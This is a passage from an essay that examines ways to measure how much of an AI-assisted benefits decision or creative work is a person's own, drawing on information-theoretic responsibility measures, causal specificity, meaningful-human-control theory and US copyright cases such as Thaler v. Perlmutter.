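| 2 | Weak | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Weak | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six conditions, the predicted shares correlated with the measured shares at 0.98, and the measured shares correlated with felt contributions at 0.94. The model therefore predicted very well which conditions would produce larger human shares, including the surprising last condition, where weak judges rightly relied less on a much better system.

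Although the predicted and measured shares were highly correlated, they sometimes differed widely. In both experiments, weak judges with an accurate system contributed more than three times the predicted share because they relied too much on their own judgment. Statistical analysis suggested that participants judged their contribution mainly by how good they thought the system was, rather than by observing what they contributed. An officer who admires the software may therefore underestimate how often they overrule it.

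### Random departures and consistent ones

The officer who tosses a coin scores a perfect 1, although the toss has nothing to do with the tenant. Even the stamper would score 0.08 in the balanced example by misclicking once in a hundred cases. The formula counts everything that the machine's output leaves unexplained as the person's contribution, on the assumption that the system has no other source of noise.

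The measure can be defended as a measure of causation, but it is a poor guide to authorship. If an officer tosses a coin and the tenant gets her grant on heads, the officer did cause the outcome, and the draft had no influence on it. Yet nobody would say that a decision becomes more an officer's own as the officer stops thinking about it.

The rational person in the model would depart from a recommendation only when their own evidence outweighed it, so random departures don't affect the *predicted* share. They do affect the measured share, which an agency would calculate from its records. In the first experiment, for example, weak judges using the accurate system had a combined sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3. The judges would have scored better by copying the light, so at least some of their additional "contribution" consisted of mistakes.

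One possible repair is to count only the departures that the case itself explains. If F stands for the relevant facts in the file, the formula becomes

[H(Z | Y) − H(Z | Y, F)] ÷ H(Z)

Suppose two officers in the balanced office each depart from one recommendation in ten. One does so exactly when the draft has overlooked a tenant's sick pay, and the other decides by rolling a ten-sided die. Both have a share of 0.47 by the original formula. The repaired formula leaves the first officer's score at 0.47 and reduces the second's to 0, because no fact about the tenants predicts the die. F is difficult to choose because no two files are identical, so an F that includes every detail will appear to explain the die rolls as well. The agency has to decide which facts are relevant before it can use the repaired formula.

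The repair doesn't solve the opposite problem, which is that the measure gives no credit for perfectly consistent changes. Suppose an editor cuts every grant by exactly $100. Every tenant gets less, and the but-for test would identify the editor as the cause each time. Yet the draft predicts the letter perfectly, so the editor's share is 0. An officer who reversed every recommendation would also score 0, as would a selector who always chose the most generous of the four drafts. The rule-writer scores 0 too, because a fixed policy adds no variation beyond what is already in the drafts.

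In these cases, the formula measures how *unpredictable* a person's influence is, given the draft, and not how large it is.

### When the officer and the system agree

The checker and the stamper both send out every draft unchanged, so both score 0. This is the most serious objection to using the measure for authorship.

The best reply is that the formula measures only unique contribution, which excludes anything the machine also supplied, and a checker who always agrees with the machine contributes nothing unique. Reversing the calculation shows what this leaves out. If the checker writes down a view of each case before opening the draft, knowing those views removes all uncertainty about the decisions, so the *system's* unique share is also 0. All the variation comes from information that both parties supply. The stamper has no view to write down, so the system's unique share of the stamper's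 decisions is 1.

| Officer | Officer's unique share | System's unique share |
|---|---|---|
| Stamper | 0 | 1 |
| Checker | 0 | 0 |

The agency can distinguish the two officers only if it records their independent views and calculates both shares. A human share of 0 doesn't by itself show that the machine made the decision alone.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real workplace where the score for unique human contribution was 0. At an Israeli dairy, a sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. Occasionally a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty, but 99.975% of the alerts are correct. The operators estimated that nine times out of ten they could tell for themselves whether the tank was empty, mostly by remembering when they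 had last filled it.

Suppose an alert arrives and the operator believes the tank is full. The alert is so reliable that the tank still has a 99.8% chance of being empty. Leaving the control room to check an empty tank costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full one costs 5,040. The expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for flushing, so the operator should always obey the alert. An operator who follows this policy has a human share of 0, even though managers may blame the operator for flushing a full tank.

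The score seems right for the dairy, where the operator's own opinion could make no sensible difference. But an operator who obeys after working out the odds gets the same score as one who presses the button out of habit. The checker's case is different because the checker doesn't defer to the draft at all.

### A share of one past decision

The measures so far describe averages over many cases, which may not help a tenant who wants to know who decided her application. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes three measures for past decisions. The first applies the original formula to the record of repeated decisions. The other two are for a single decision, and measure how much of the information behind it came from the person and how reasonable the person's action was.

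To find the person's share of the information, they compare three sets of probabilities: those that a rational person would assign using only the machine's information, using only their own information, and using both. If D is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, then

information share = D(both, machine's) ÷ [D(both, machine's) + D(both, person's)]

In one example, an alarm system signals a problem. The alarm alone would make a problem 72% likely, but the person's observations would make it only 1% likely. Combining the two gives 8%, which is much closer to the person's figure, so the person's share of the information is 79%.

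If the person's information and the machine's lead to exactly the same probabilities, the formula gives the person 0.5. This is an improvement for the checker, who would get half the credit for the information behind the tenant's grant. The stamper would still get 0, having learned nothing from the file.

This calculation is of limited help because it assumes that the two sources are independent, whereas the checker and the system read the same file. It also assumes that the person used the information as a rational person would, so an officer who read the tenant's file carefully but approved the draft without thinking about the file again would get the same share as the checker.

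The measure of reasonableness compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one available:

reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action) ÷ e^(value of the best action)

In the alarm example, the expected value is 7.6 points for ignoring the alarm and −8.4 for acting on it. Ignoring it is therefore fully reasonable and scores 1, even if there turns out to be a problem, as there will be 8% of the time. This sensibly keeps bad luck out of the assessment. But the score for the worse action depends on the units, so an agency would rate its officers differently if it counted in hundreds of dollars instead of dollars. In the original points, acting on the alarm scores practically 0. If each point were worth 100 of the original ones, the expected values would be 0.076 and −0.084, and the same action would score 0.85.

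### Changing officers and changing systems

The original formula assumes that the sequence of cases is *stationary*, meaning that the probabilities don't change over time, and *ergodic*, meaning that a long enough record shows those probabilities accurately. Offices rarely meet these conditions, because officers learn, get tired and hear about mistakes, and the agency replaces the software.

Mixing different periods can distort the score badly. Suppose an officer in the balanced office follows every recommendation in the morning and decides by coin toss in the afternoon. The human share is 0 for the morning and 1 for the afternoon. Over the whole day, the officer departs from a quarter of the recommendations, and the formula gives 0.81, whereas the average of the two halves is 0.5.

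Douer and Meyer recommend calculating the share repeatedly to see whether it stabilizes, or restricting the calculation to stable periods. In their experiments, they discarded the first 50 trials with each system as practice. An agency could start a new period with each software update, but shorter periods contain fewer cases. With only 100 cases, an officer who departs from one recommendation scores 0.08 and an officer who departs from three scores 0.19, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

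Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, propose a more ambitious model for decisions made under changing conditions. It relies on the strength of causes instead of a stable distribution. They found that a system must be very good at detection to influence people much, but that even an excellent system is unlikely to sway a person who is also good at detection. The human share can therefore change sharply when fatigue or something else reduces the person's ability. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff". An officer who contributes substantially at ten in the morning might be close to rubber-stamping by five in the afternoon. The model answers the objection that conditions change, but an agency using it would have to know how its officers' abilities vary over the day.

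### The human share of a generated text

A letter to a tenant contains much more than an outcome, and the officer may have shaped it by giving the system instructions instead of correcting its draft. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of contribution by how much of a text the person's prompt explains. Douer and Meyer's measure does the opposite, crediting the person with what the machine's output does not explain.

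A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment, so we can calculate how probable it finds a whole text y. The negative logarithm of that probability is the text's *self-information*, I(y), or how surprising the text is to the model. Seeing the prompt x usually makes the text less surprising, and the reduction is the *mutual information*, I(x; y). The human contribution is the ratio of the two:

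human contribution = I(x; y) ÷ I(y)

If a letter has 100 units of surprise without the officer's prompt and 40 with it, the officer's contribution is 0.6.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on news articles, poems and abstracts of papers and patents, with 2,000 originals of each kind. They asked language models to polish the full original, or to write a new text from a summary, a title or a subject. The scores fell in that order, as expected if less detailed prompts contribute less. In 1,500 pairs of texts, the measure agreed with human judges 95.93% of the time on which text had the larger human contribution.

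Two features of the test limit what that figure shows. The researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the hardest comparisons. They also defined human contribution for the judges as the proportion of the text's information that came from the human input. The judges' agreement therefore shows that the formula captures this definition, but not that people ordinarily mean this by contribution.

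The score also depends on things the person didn't do. Asking for a longer text from the same title lowers the score, as does raising the model's *temperature*, which makes its word choices more random. An officer's share of a letter could therefore fall because an engineer raised the temperature, even if the officer's instructions stayed the same.

Random material can raise the score, as it does in Douer and Meyer's model. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, put eight meaningless codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", into prompts and asked the model to copy them into its article. Such a code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so it gets nearly full credit. On 30 news items, a title with eight codes scored higher than a prompt that supplied the article's key ideas.

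To confirm that the codes were responsible, Amin and colleagues also scored the same texts with and without showing the codes to the evaluating model. The score was higher with the codes visible in all 2,100 pairings of a news article and a model, by 32 to 51 points out of 100 on average. They explain this by showing that the score is an average over the parts of a text, weighted by how surprising each part is. Suppose the body of an article has 400 units of surprise and a score of 0.40, while a string of codes has 100 units and a score of 0.95. The whole text then scores (0.8 × 0.40) + (0.2 × 0.95), or 0.51, even if the codes are unimportant.

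Benefits letters are full of such strings. An officer who pasted in the tenant's case number, her landlord's name and a bank reference could get more credit than one who told the system to grant the application because of her illness. The word "grant" is very predictable, even though it matters most to the tenant.

*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) scores a document's facts rather than its original wording. The method extracts the facts and has a model write a new version from them, then removes facts until the new version is no more surprising than what the model would write from a description of the task alone. The score is the proportion of facts removed. For 100 news articles, with only the headline as the task description, the human-written originals had a median score of 0.7 and articles by the same model had a median of 0. Translating the human articles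 into German or Korean and back changed the scores little, so a person who had a model translate their work would keep most of the credit.

This is probably a better measure of what somebody *adds* to a text, although an invented fact could score as high as a true one if it was equally surprising. But it brings back the problem of agreement. If the task description contained the tenant's file and the office's policy, a good model would often reach the same decision as the checker for the same reasons. A letter the checker wrote without help would then score close to 0.

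Any method that relies only on the final text and the recorded prompt is also limited because neither shows who thought of the ideas in the prompt. An officer might have worked out the reasons for a grant alone or copied them from another AI system, and the two prompts could be identical. If the officer's true contribution would be 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second, the safest estimate is 0.4, which is wrong by 0.4 either way. Amin and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error from the same evidence, however good its model of language. To do better, the agency would need evidence of how the officer arrived at the prompt, such as earlier notes or a log of other systems the officer used.

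## Control over the features that matter

Under an information measure, an officer can get more credit for pasting in a bank reference than for deciding to grant the application, because the reference is harder to predict. With the last of the four measures, we avoid this by listing the features of the decision that matter and finding out which of them the officer could set, and how precisely. The tenant's grant has five such features: its outcome, amount, duration, conditions and reasons.

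### Influence

The but-for test covers only whether an event would have happened. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), the philosopher David Lewis also considered how and when it would have happened. On his account, one event *influences* another if there is a substantial range of fairly similar alternatives to the first, and at least some of them would have led to a different version of the second.

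In Lewis's example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who obey the senior officer when orders conflict. The soldiers would have advanced if either had kept quiet, so the but-for test doesn't distinguish between the two. But the soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

The checker's view determined what the letter said, just as the major's order prevails over the sergeant's. The letter would have changed if the checker's view had changed, but not if only the draft had. In the stamper's office, the draft determines what the letter says.

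This works only if we vary the officer's view of the case. Varying the keystrokes wouldn't tell the stamper and the editor apart, because both use the same screen with the same box for the amount, and if the stamper had typed "700" into it, the letter would have said $700. Their views do tell them apart, because the editor has a view about the amount that the letter follows, while the stamper has no view of the case.

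We should also look for the effect in the decision the officer reaches rather than in the letter the office sends, as the case of the hidden software fault suggests. Lewis discusses Frankfurt's similar case and concludes that Jones's state of mind still caused his behavior through a chain of steps, each influencing the next, and that this is enough to make the action Jones's own.

Lewis thought that influence comes in degrees "in a rough and multidimensional way", depending on how many alternatives there are, how varied they are and how much their effects differ. Goh (2020), in *Strevens's Counterexample to Lewis's “Causation as Influence”, and Degrees of Causation*, argues that the theory doesn't properly account for degrees of causation. A more pressing problem for the benefits office is that all differences count equally under the theory. An officer who rewords every paragraph changes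 the letter a great deal without changing the money the tenant will live on.

### Dials and switches

Philosophers of biology have tried to make degrees of influence more precise. They asked whether DNA has a special role in producing RNA, when cells also need an enzyme, the polymerase, to make it. Many different changes to the DNA sequence lead to many different RNA sequences, while changes to the polymerase mostly slow or stop production. A cause with the first kind of effect has high *causal specificity*. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) connects this idea with Lewis's concept of influence.

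Woodward uses a radio as an illustration. The on-off switch determines whether you hear anything, and the tuning dial determines which station you hear. In the office, the stamp works like the switch, and the box for the amount works like the dial.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned the idea into a number:

specificity = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, and H(E | Ĉ) is what remains once somebody has *set* the cause. The hat marks this intervention. The difference is the mutual information between the effect and interventions on the cause. An officer who can set any of eight equally likely amounts has 3 bits of control over the amount, and one who can only grant or refuse has 1 bit of control over the outcome. Simoes (2024) describes a closely related quantity, causal information gain, which researchers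 have proposed as a way to choose the variable that gives the most control over a target.

Douer and Meyer's human share uses the same kind of uncertainty but calculates it from the office's records. Imagining an intervention instead removes two odd results. An editor who cuts every grant by exactly $100 had a share of 0, but the letters change if we set the cut at $50 or $200, so this editor controls the amount. The checker also had a share of 0 but has full control by the new measure, because a different view would have produced a different letter. An agency can't set an officer's views directly, but it could give the officer an altered file with the original draft and see which features of the letter change to match the altered file.

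The number depends on which settings of the cause we consider and how likely we take each to be. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined without those probabilities. Suppose that when the system drafts $900, the editor keeps it nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the seven other amounts at random. The editor then uses 0.75 bits of control over the amount. To measure how much control the editor has, we treat all eight amounts as equally likely, which gives 3 bits.

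Biologists' disputes can depend on this choice. *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* (Ferreira Ruiz, 2021) reports that Griffiths and colleagues used the measure to argue that some other factors in the cell are nearly as specific as DNA, while the philosopher Marcel Weber used it to argue that DNA is more specific than all of them. They disagreed partly about the range of variation to count. For authorship, the control an officer has seems more relevant than the control they use, as long as they would use it if the draft were wrong. An editor who leaves a correct amount unchanged still controls it. Causal shares couldn't capture this part of the editor's work.

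Ferreira Ruiz argues that specificity combines two independent things, the number of options (*repertoire*) and how neatly settings of the cause match up with versions of the effect (*connectedness*). One of her imagined car radios has four dial positions, each with its own station. Another has twenty positions, of which twelve carry one program, three carry a second, and the other five each carry a different one. If every position is equally likely, the first dial gives 2 bits of control and the second about 1.93. The scores are almost equal, even though the second radio offers more programs (seven) and its positions match up with them less neatly. Ferreira Ruiz sees no systematic way to rank two causes when one has the larger repertoire and the other has better connectedness.

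A score in bits can also hide how much the officer leaves open. Suppose an officer chooses only "low" or "high", and the system then picks one of two amounts in that band at random. The officer has 1 bit of control, the same as an officer with a grant-or-refuse button, but the first has settled half of what there was to settle and the second all of it. Dividing by the total brings this out:

control over a feature = bits the officer settles ÷ bits needed to specify the feature

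The officer with the bands scores 1/2 and the officer with the button scores 1.

### Scoring the tenant's grant

Suppose there are eight possible amounts, and four possibilities each for the duration, the conditions and the main ground given in the reasons, all equally likely. The checker controls all five features, and the stamper controls none. The editor has complete control over the amount but no control over the other features. The selector's four drafts all grant the application. They offer two amounts, each with two alternative grounds, so the selector settles 1 of the 3 bits in the amount and 1 of the 2 bits in the reasons. For the rule-writer, we count only the income limit and assume it settles the outcome.

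We calculate a single score for each officer by multiplying their control over each feature by the feature's weight and adding the results. In the last two columns, the favored feature has 60% of the weight and each of the others has 10%.

| Officer | Control over features | Equal weights | Outcome favored | Reasons favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | all five: 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Editor | amount: 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
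| Selector | amount: 1/3, reasons: 1/2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Rule-writer | outcome: 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Stamper | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the editor ties with the rule-writer, and both are slightly ahead of the selector. Giving more weight to the outcome puts the rule-writer far ahead of the other two, while giving more weight to the reasons puts the selector first of the three. The checker stays at the top and the stamper at the bottom whatever the weights, because no other officer has more control than the checker, or less than the stamper, over any feature.

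Equal weights are no more neutral than the others, since the score still depends on how the agency divides the list into features. If it counted three conditions as three features instead of one, the editor's score would fall from 1/5 to 1/7 for the same work.

Features can also depend on one another. A refusal has no amount, so the editor controls only the amount of a grant and nothing in a refusal. How much of a decision is the editor's own therefore depends on whether the system selects a grant or a refusal.

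### Who sets the weights

The tenant wants to know whether she will keep her home, so she would give most of the weight to the outcome and much of the rest to the amount. An agency worried about its budget might care most about amounts. A court that can't substitute its own judgment for a referee's, as in Nevada, has to focus on whether the reasons are sound. Officers who set the weights themselves would be tempted to favor the features they control. An agency would be tempted to do the same for its staff, and if they edited only amounts, it could declare that the amount makes up most of the decision.

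In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) face a similar problem when they ask whose reasons an automated system should follow. They treat this as a question about values, which their theory does not settle. They suggest that a self-driving car should always obey the traffic rules set by the public authority and sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of those rules.

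By the same reasoning, the weights for a hardship grant should come from the grant's legal purpose, and a court should settle disputes about that purpose. Neither the officer's preferences nor the agency's have special authority. The tenant's preferences aren't decisive either, but they are good evidence because the grant exists to deal with her hardship. Weights that made the outcome a minor feature would be hard to defend.

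Weights are often unnecessary, because they are needed only to rank officers who control different things. If the tenant appeals against the amount, she needs to know who controlled it, which she can't learn from a score of 0.20 for the whole decision. She could learn it from a list of features with a name beside each, much like what Baron and colleagues recommend for causal contributions. Copyright law goes further and concentrates on one kind of feature, the expression in a work.

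### Choosing among drafts

Choosing one of four drafts gives the selector at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control. Each further bit requires twice as many drafts, so 1,024 drafts would give at most 10 bits. A selector who habitually favors some drafts exercises less than the maximum. For example, one who takes the first of four drafts 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time exercises about 1.36 bits.

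The system settles the rest by drawing up the shortlist. With eight amounts and four possibilities each for duration, conditions and grounds, there are 512 possible grants, and specifying one takes 9 bits. The system settles 7 of those bits by cutting the 512 grants to four before the selector sees them. The selector also has no control over anything on which the drafts agree. If all four refuse the tenant, the selector can only decide how to word the refusal.

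A selector's control is easy to overstate when features come in packages. Suppose the four drafts all differ in duration, conditions and grounds. Choosing one of them settles only 2 bits in total, although counting each feature separately would give 2 bits for each, or 6 in all. A selector who wants the six-month grant has to accept the conditions and grounds that come with it. In the scored example, both amounts were available with both grounds, so the selector could choose the amount and the grounds separately.

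Bits don't measure importance, either. If two drafts grant the application and two refuse it, one of the selector's 2 bits determines whether the tenant gets any money, which matters more than any number of bits that only affect phrasing.

Restricting a person's choice can improve the decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that propose a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one. If the set contains one answer, the system goes ahead alone, and otherwise a person chooses. On certain tasks, the combination is more accurate when the person has to choose from the set. An agency might therefore have good reason to shorten the selector's list, even though the decisions would then be less the selector's own.

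### Control without understanding

Someone could fairly object that a person who controls a decision without understanding it, or without having reasons for it, is not its author. For example, an officer could pick the amount by rolling an eight-sided die. The officer's action would settle all 3 bits, but the amount would hardly reflect the officer's judgment of what the tenant needs.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their theory partly to deal with this gap. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but had not explained in detail what would make control meaningful. A person can be part of the process and only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that are under only causal control to people acting under a powerful drug or a phobia, whose minds cause their behavior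 without governing it rationally. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition requires the system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant human beings and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. One example is image-recognition software that learned to tell wolves from huskies and did well on new pictures, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A drafting system could similarly grant the right applications because sick people's files tend to contain hospital letterheads, and then refuse a tenant whose doctor wrote on plain paper.

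The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects. The same person has to meet both parts. The condition isn't met if the benefits system's engineers know that it overlooks sick pay but assume that officers will catch the errors, and the stamper expects to answer for any mistakes but believes the system doesn't make them.

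Tracing comes from how philosophers explain a drunk driver's guilt. The driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. The stamper's ignorance of the tenant's file likewise traces back to a choice not to read it. That choice is a reason to blame the stamper for a wrongful refusal, but the stamper did not decide on the refusal, just as the driver did not decide to crash.

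Sterz and colleagues concentrate on the individual who oversees a system. They argue that this person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what they could do and what would follow.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
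- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do what the role requires, which Sterz and colleagues take to be mainly reducing risks.

On their account, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), losing the first condition seemed to weaken people's sense of the second. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

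The stamper has causal power but lacks epistemic access, while the editor has both for the amount. The checker's routine matches a precaution that Sterz and colleagues discuss, showing people the system's output only after they have made up their own minds. Sterz and colleagues also point out that an officer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. Under such a rule, the editor could still use the box to change the amount but would do so less often, and an agency that looked only at the screen would miss the change in behavior.

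A person can be the author of a decision without having good intentions. An officer who reads the tenant's file and refuses her out of spite oversees badly but is still the author of the refusal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a similar conclusion about a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon is under meaningful human control, which is part of why the commander is culpable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter view, on which a system must respond to reasons that really count in favor of an action, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. That may be the right standard for a safe system, but it is too strict for authorship, because it would mean nobody could be the author of a decision made for bad reasons.

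Both theories combine degrees with a minimum. Sterz and colleagues call effectiveness "a matter of degrees" and use "effective" on its own to mean effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how much is enough. Tracking also comes in degrees, since a system can respond to more or fewer of the relevant reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a "sufficient" response. Tracing sets a minimum of one person. Under both theories, the required level can vary with the setting, so a care robot, for example, may need to respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. A threshold that varies this way suits a standard for safe control better than it suits authorship, for the reasons discussed in the bus pass and rent examples.

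The objection is right about the die, so the measure needs another requirement. It already varies the officer's view of the case instead of the officer's keystrokes, and we can also require that view to respond to the relevant facts as the officer understands them. The editor's amount meets this requirement because the editor would raise it on learning that the tenant owed more rent. An amount set by rolling a die does not, since the roll would come out the same whatever the tenant owed. The officer who rolled the die is still answerable for choosing that method, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say of anyone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin.

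This points toward a mixed view of authorship, with a minimum and degrees above it. The minimum is needed because an officer's view of a feature depends on reasons only if they understand enough of the case. Above it, the decision is more their own when they control more of the features that matter. They needn't be able to put their understanding into words easily. Sterz and colleagues count somebody who slams a stop button milliseconds before an accident as having made a real decision, and an experienced officer may see at once that $900 is too little before working out why.

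### The pattern and the single case

The rule-writer scored 0.60 when the outcome had most of the weight, which is surprising for somebody who has never heard of the tenant. To see what went wrong, suppose the rule-writer chose the income limit from 16 equally likely levels, and the tenant's income would have qualified her under half of them. In her case alone, the choice of limit completely determines the outcome, which is 1 bit of information. The same is true for anyone else with a similar income.

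But the rule-writer made only one choice, a limit from 16 levels, which settles at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Across a hundred applications, that is at most 0.04 bits per case. A checker who decides the same hundred cases one by one, with grants and refusals equally likely, settles 100 bits. The rule-writer can change the limit for the tenant only by changing it for every other applicant too. The selector's packages raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

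A longer policy would give the rule-writer more bits, and one detailed enough to pick out a single household would give the rule-writer control over a single case. Ordinary policies deal with kinds of people. The rule-writer alone decided that tenants above a certain income get nothing, but someone or something else had to find that this tenant was above the limit.

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about whether control at this distance is enough. Some insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others hold that commanders keep sufficient control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon, even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can operate at a distance, and that a system may track the reasons of its designers, legislators or policy-makers. *Human-controllable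 AI* (2025) likewise describes the purpose of tracking as finding the human will behind a system, including that of legislators. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that following a procedure guarantees the understanding that tracing requires, because a commander would have to know so much about the weapon, its software and the place where it will operate.

The unsigned branch of the benefits office, taken as a whole, could therefore be under meaningful human control if the drafts follow the policy faithfully and the rule-writer understands how the system applies it. This does not settle whether the decision to refuse the tenant is the rule-writer's. The difference is clearest when the system makes a mistake. If it counts her sick pay twice and refuses her for being over the limit, the refusal goes against the rule-writer's policy, and it would be strange to call it the rule-writer's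 decision. If it reads her file correctly, the rule-writer wrote the rule that excludes her, but nobody has judged that the rule applies to her.

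## The human-authorship test in United States copyright law

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy and distribute a work. It arises as soon as someone creates the work, but in the United States the author generally has to register it before suing for infringement. The U.S. Copyright Office examines about half a million applications for registration a year, according to its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's brief in a lawsuit over a prize-winning AI image. Its examiners have to accept, refuse or narrow each claim, and for works made with AI systems they have to decide which human contributions are enough for copyright.

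### Sarony, Feist and Thaler

In the 1880s a lithography company copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde and argued that a photograph has no author because a camera mechanically records whatever is in front of it. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). It described an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and found that the picture owed its origin to Sarony, who had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies and light, and drawn out the expression he wanted. Copyright covers a photograph only to the extent that it reflects decisions of this kind, as Neil Gorsuch wrote when he was an appeals judge.

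In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court required only that an author create a work independently and with minimal creativity, of which "even a slight amount will suffice". A telephone directory's alphabetical list of names and numbers did not meet this standard. The Court also ruled that hard work alone does not qualify a work for copyright, and that copyright covers only the parts of a work that are original to its author.

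Copyright law separates an *idea*, which anyone may use, from its *expression*, the particular form it takes. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". A woman who told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort the data was therefore not the program's author. Nor was a builder the author of floor plans when he gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch and approved the finished drawings. But authors don't have to do the physical work. One court held that a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in detail could be the author of the combined map, because the printer only transcribed what he had put together. The court required the hired person's work to be "rote or mechanical".

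Federal appeals courts have ruled that a monkey can't sue under the Copyright Act and that nobody can hold copyright in a wildflower garden, because it owes its form to nature. They upheld the copyright in a book said to contain the words of divine beings, but only because people had selected and arranged the material. In 2018 Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as its owner. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, holding that a human being must author a work "in the first instance". It relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which generally makes copyright last for the author's life plus 70 years and passes some rights to the author's widow, widower or children. Thaler's lawyers replied that the Act has accepted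 corporations as authors for more than a century, according to their Artificial Inventor page, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the case.

*Thaler* shows that a declared human contribution of zero is too small, but leaves open how much is enough. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but the court held that he had given up that argument at an earlier stage. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) points out that the judges also put aside "line-drawing disagreements" about how much an AI system may contribute to a human author's work.

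### The test as a procedure

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) addresses when work made with AI can be copyrighted. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, about half of them on this question. The vast majority agreed that existing law was adequate and that copyright should not cover purely AI-generated material, but they disagreed about how much human contribution was needed for protection. The Office concluded that using AI to assist a person's creativity does not harm the person's copyright, that examiners must decide case by case, and that prompts alone did not provide enough control to count as authorship with the technology then generally available.

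Together with the earlier cases, this gives a procedure with four steps:

1. Identify the work's expressive elements, such as its wording, composition, lighting or arrangement. Leave out facts and ideas.
2. For each element, ask whether a human both conceived it and carried it out.
3. Check that the human's elements show at least a little creativity.
4. Disclaim everything else, if it makes up more than a trivial part of the work.

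The second step grew out of a 1965 report in which the head of the Office considered works made with computers. The crucial question, according to the report, was whether the computer was merely "an assisting instrument" or had itself conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship.

To *disclaim* material is to state on the application that the claim doesn't cover it. The requirement to disclaim is much older than AI. The U.S. Copyright Office already asked about new and previously published matter on its forms in 1909, and anyone who registers a new edition of an old novel today has to exclude the novel and claim only the added introduction or illustrations. A brief description is enough. The Office does not ask applicants which tools they used or how much of the work each tool produced, so they don't have to calculate a percentage like ArtSplit's.

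Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* shows how the procedure divides a work. Kashtanova wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney, an AI image generator, using what they called "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The Office registered the book, then replaced the registration with a narrower one after learning about the AI system. It covers the text and the selection and arrangement of the pictures with the text, but not the pictures themselves. The Office added that Kashtanova's edits to individual pictures could also qualify for protection.

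The Office applied the same reasoning to a single image when it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* in early 2025. Kent Keirsey made the picture by repeatedly marking a region and having an AI system regenerate only that region. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material, so Keirsey can have rights in the composition without having any in the fragments.

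Selecting can be a form of authorship when a person selects parts and combines them. Suppose someone builds an image from 20 regions, choosing among four versions of each. There are 4²⁰ possible images, or about a trillion, and the final one exists because that person put it together. Someone who picks one of four finished images is choosing among images the system has already put together.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

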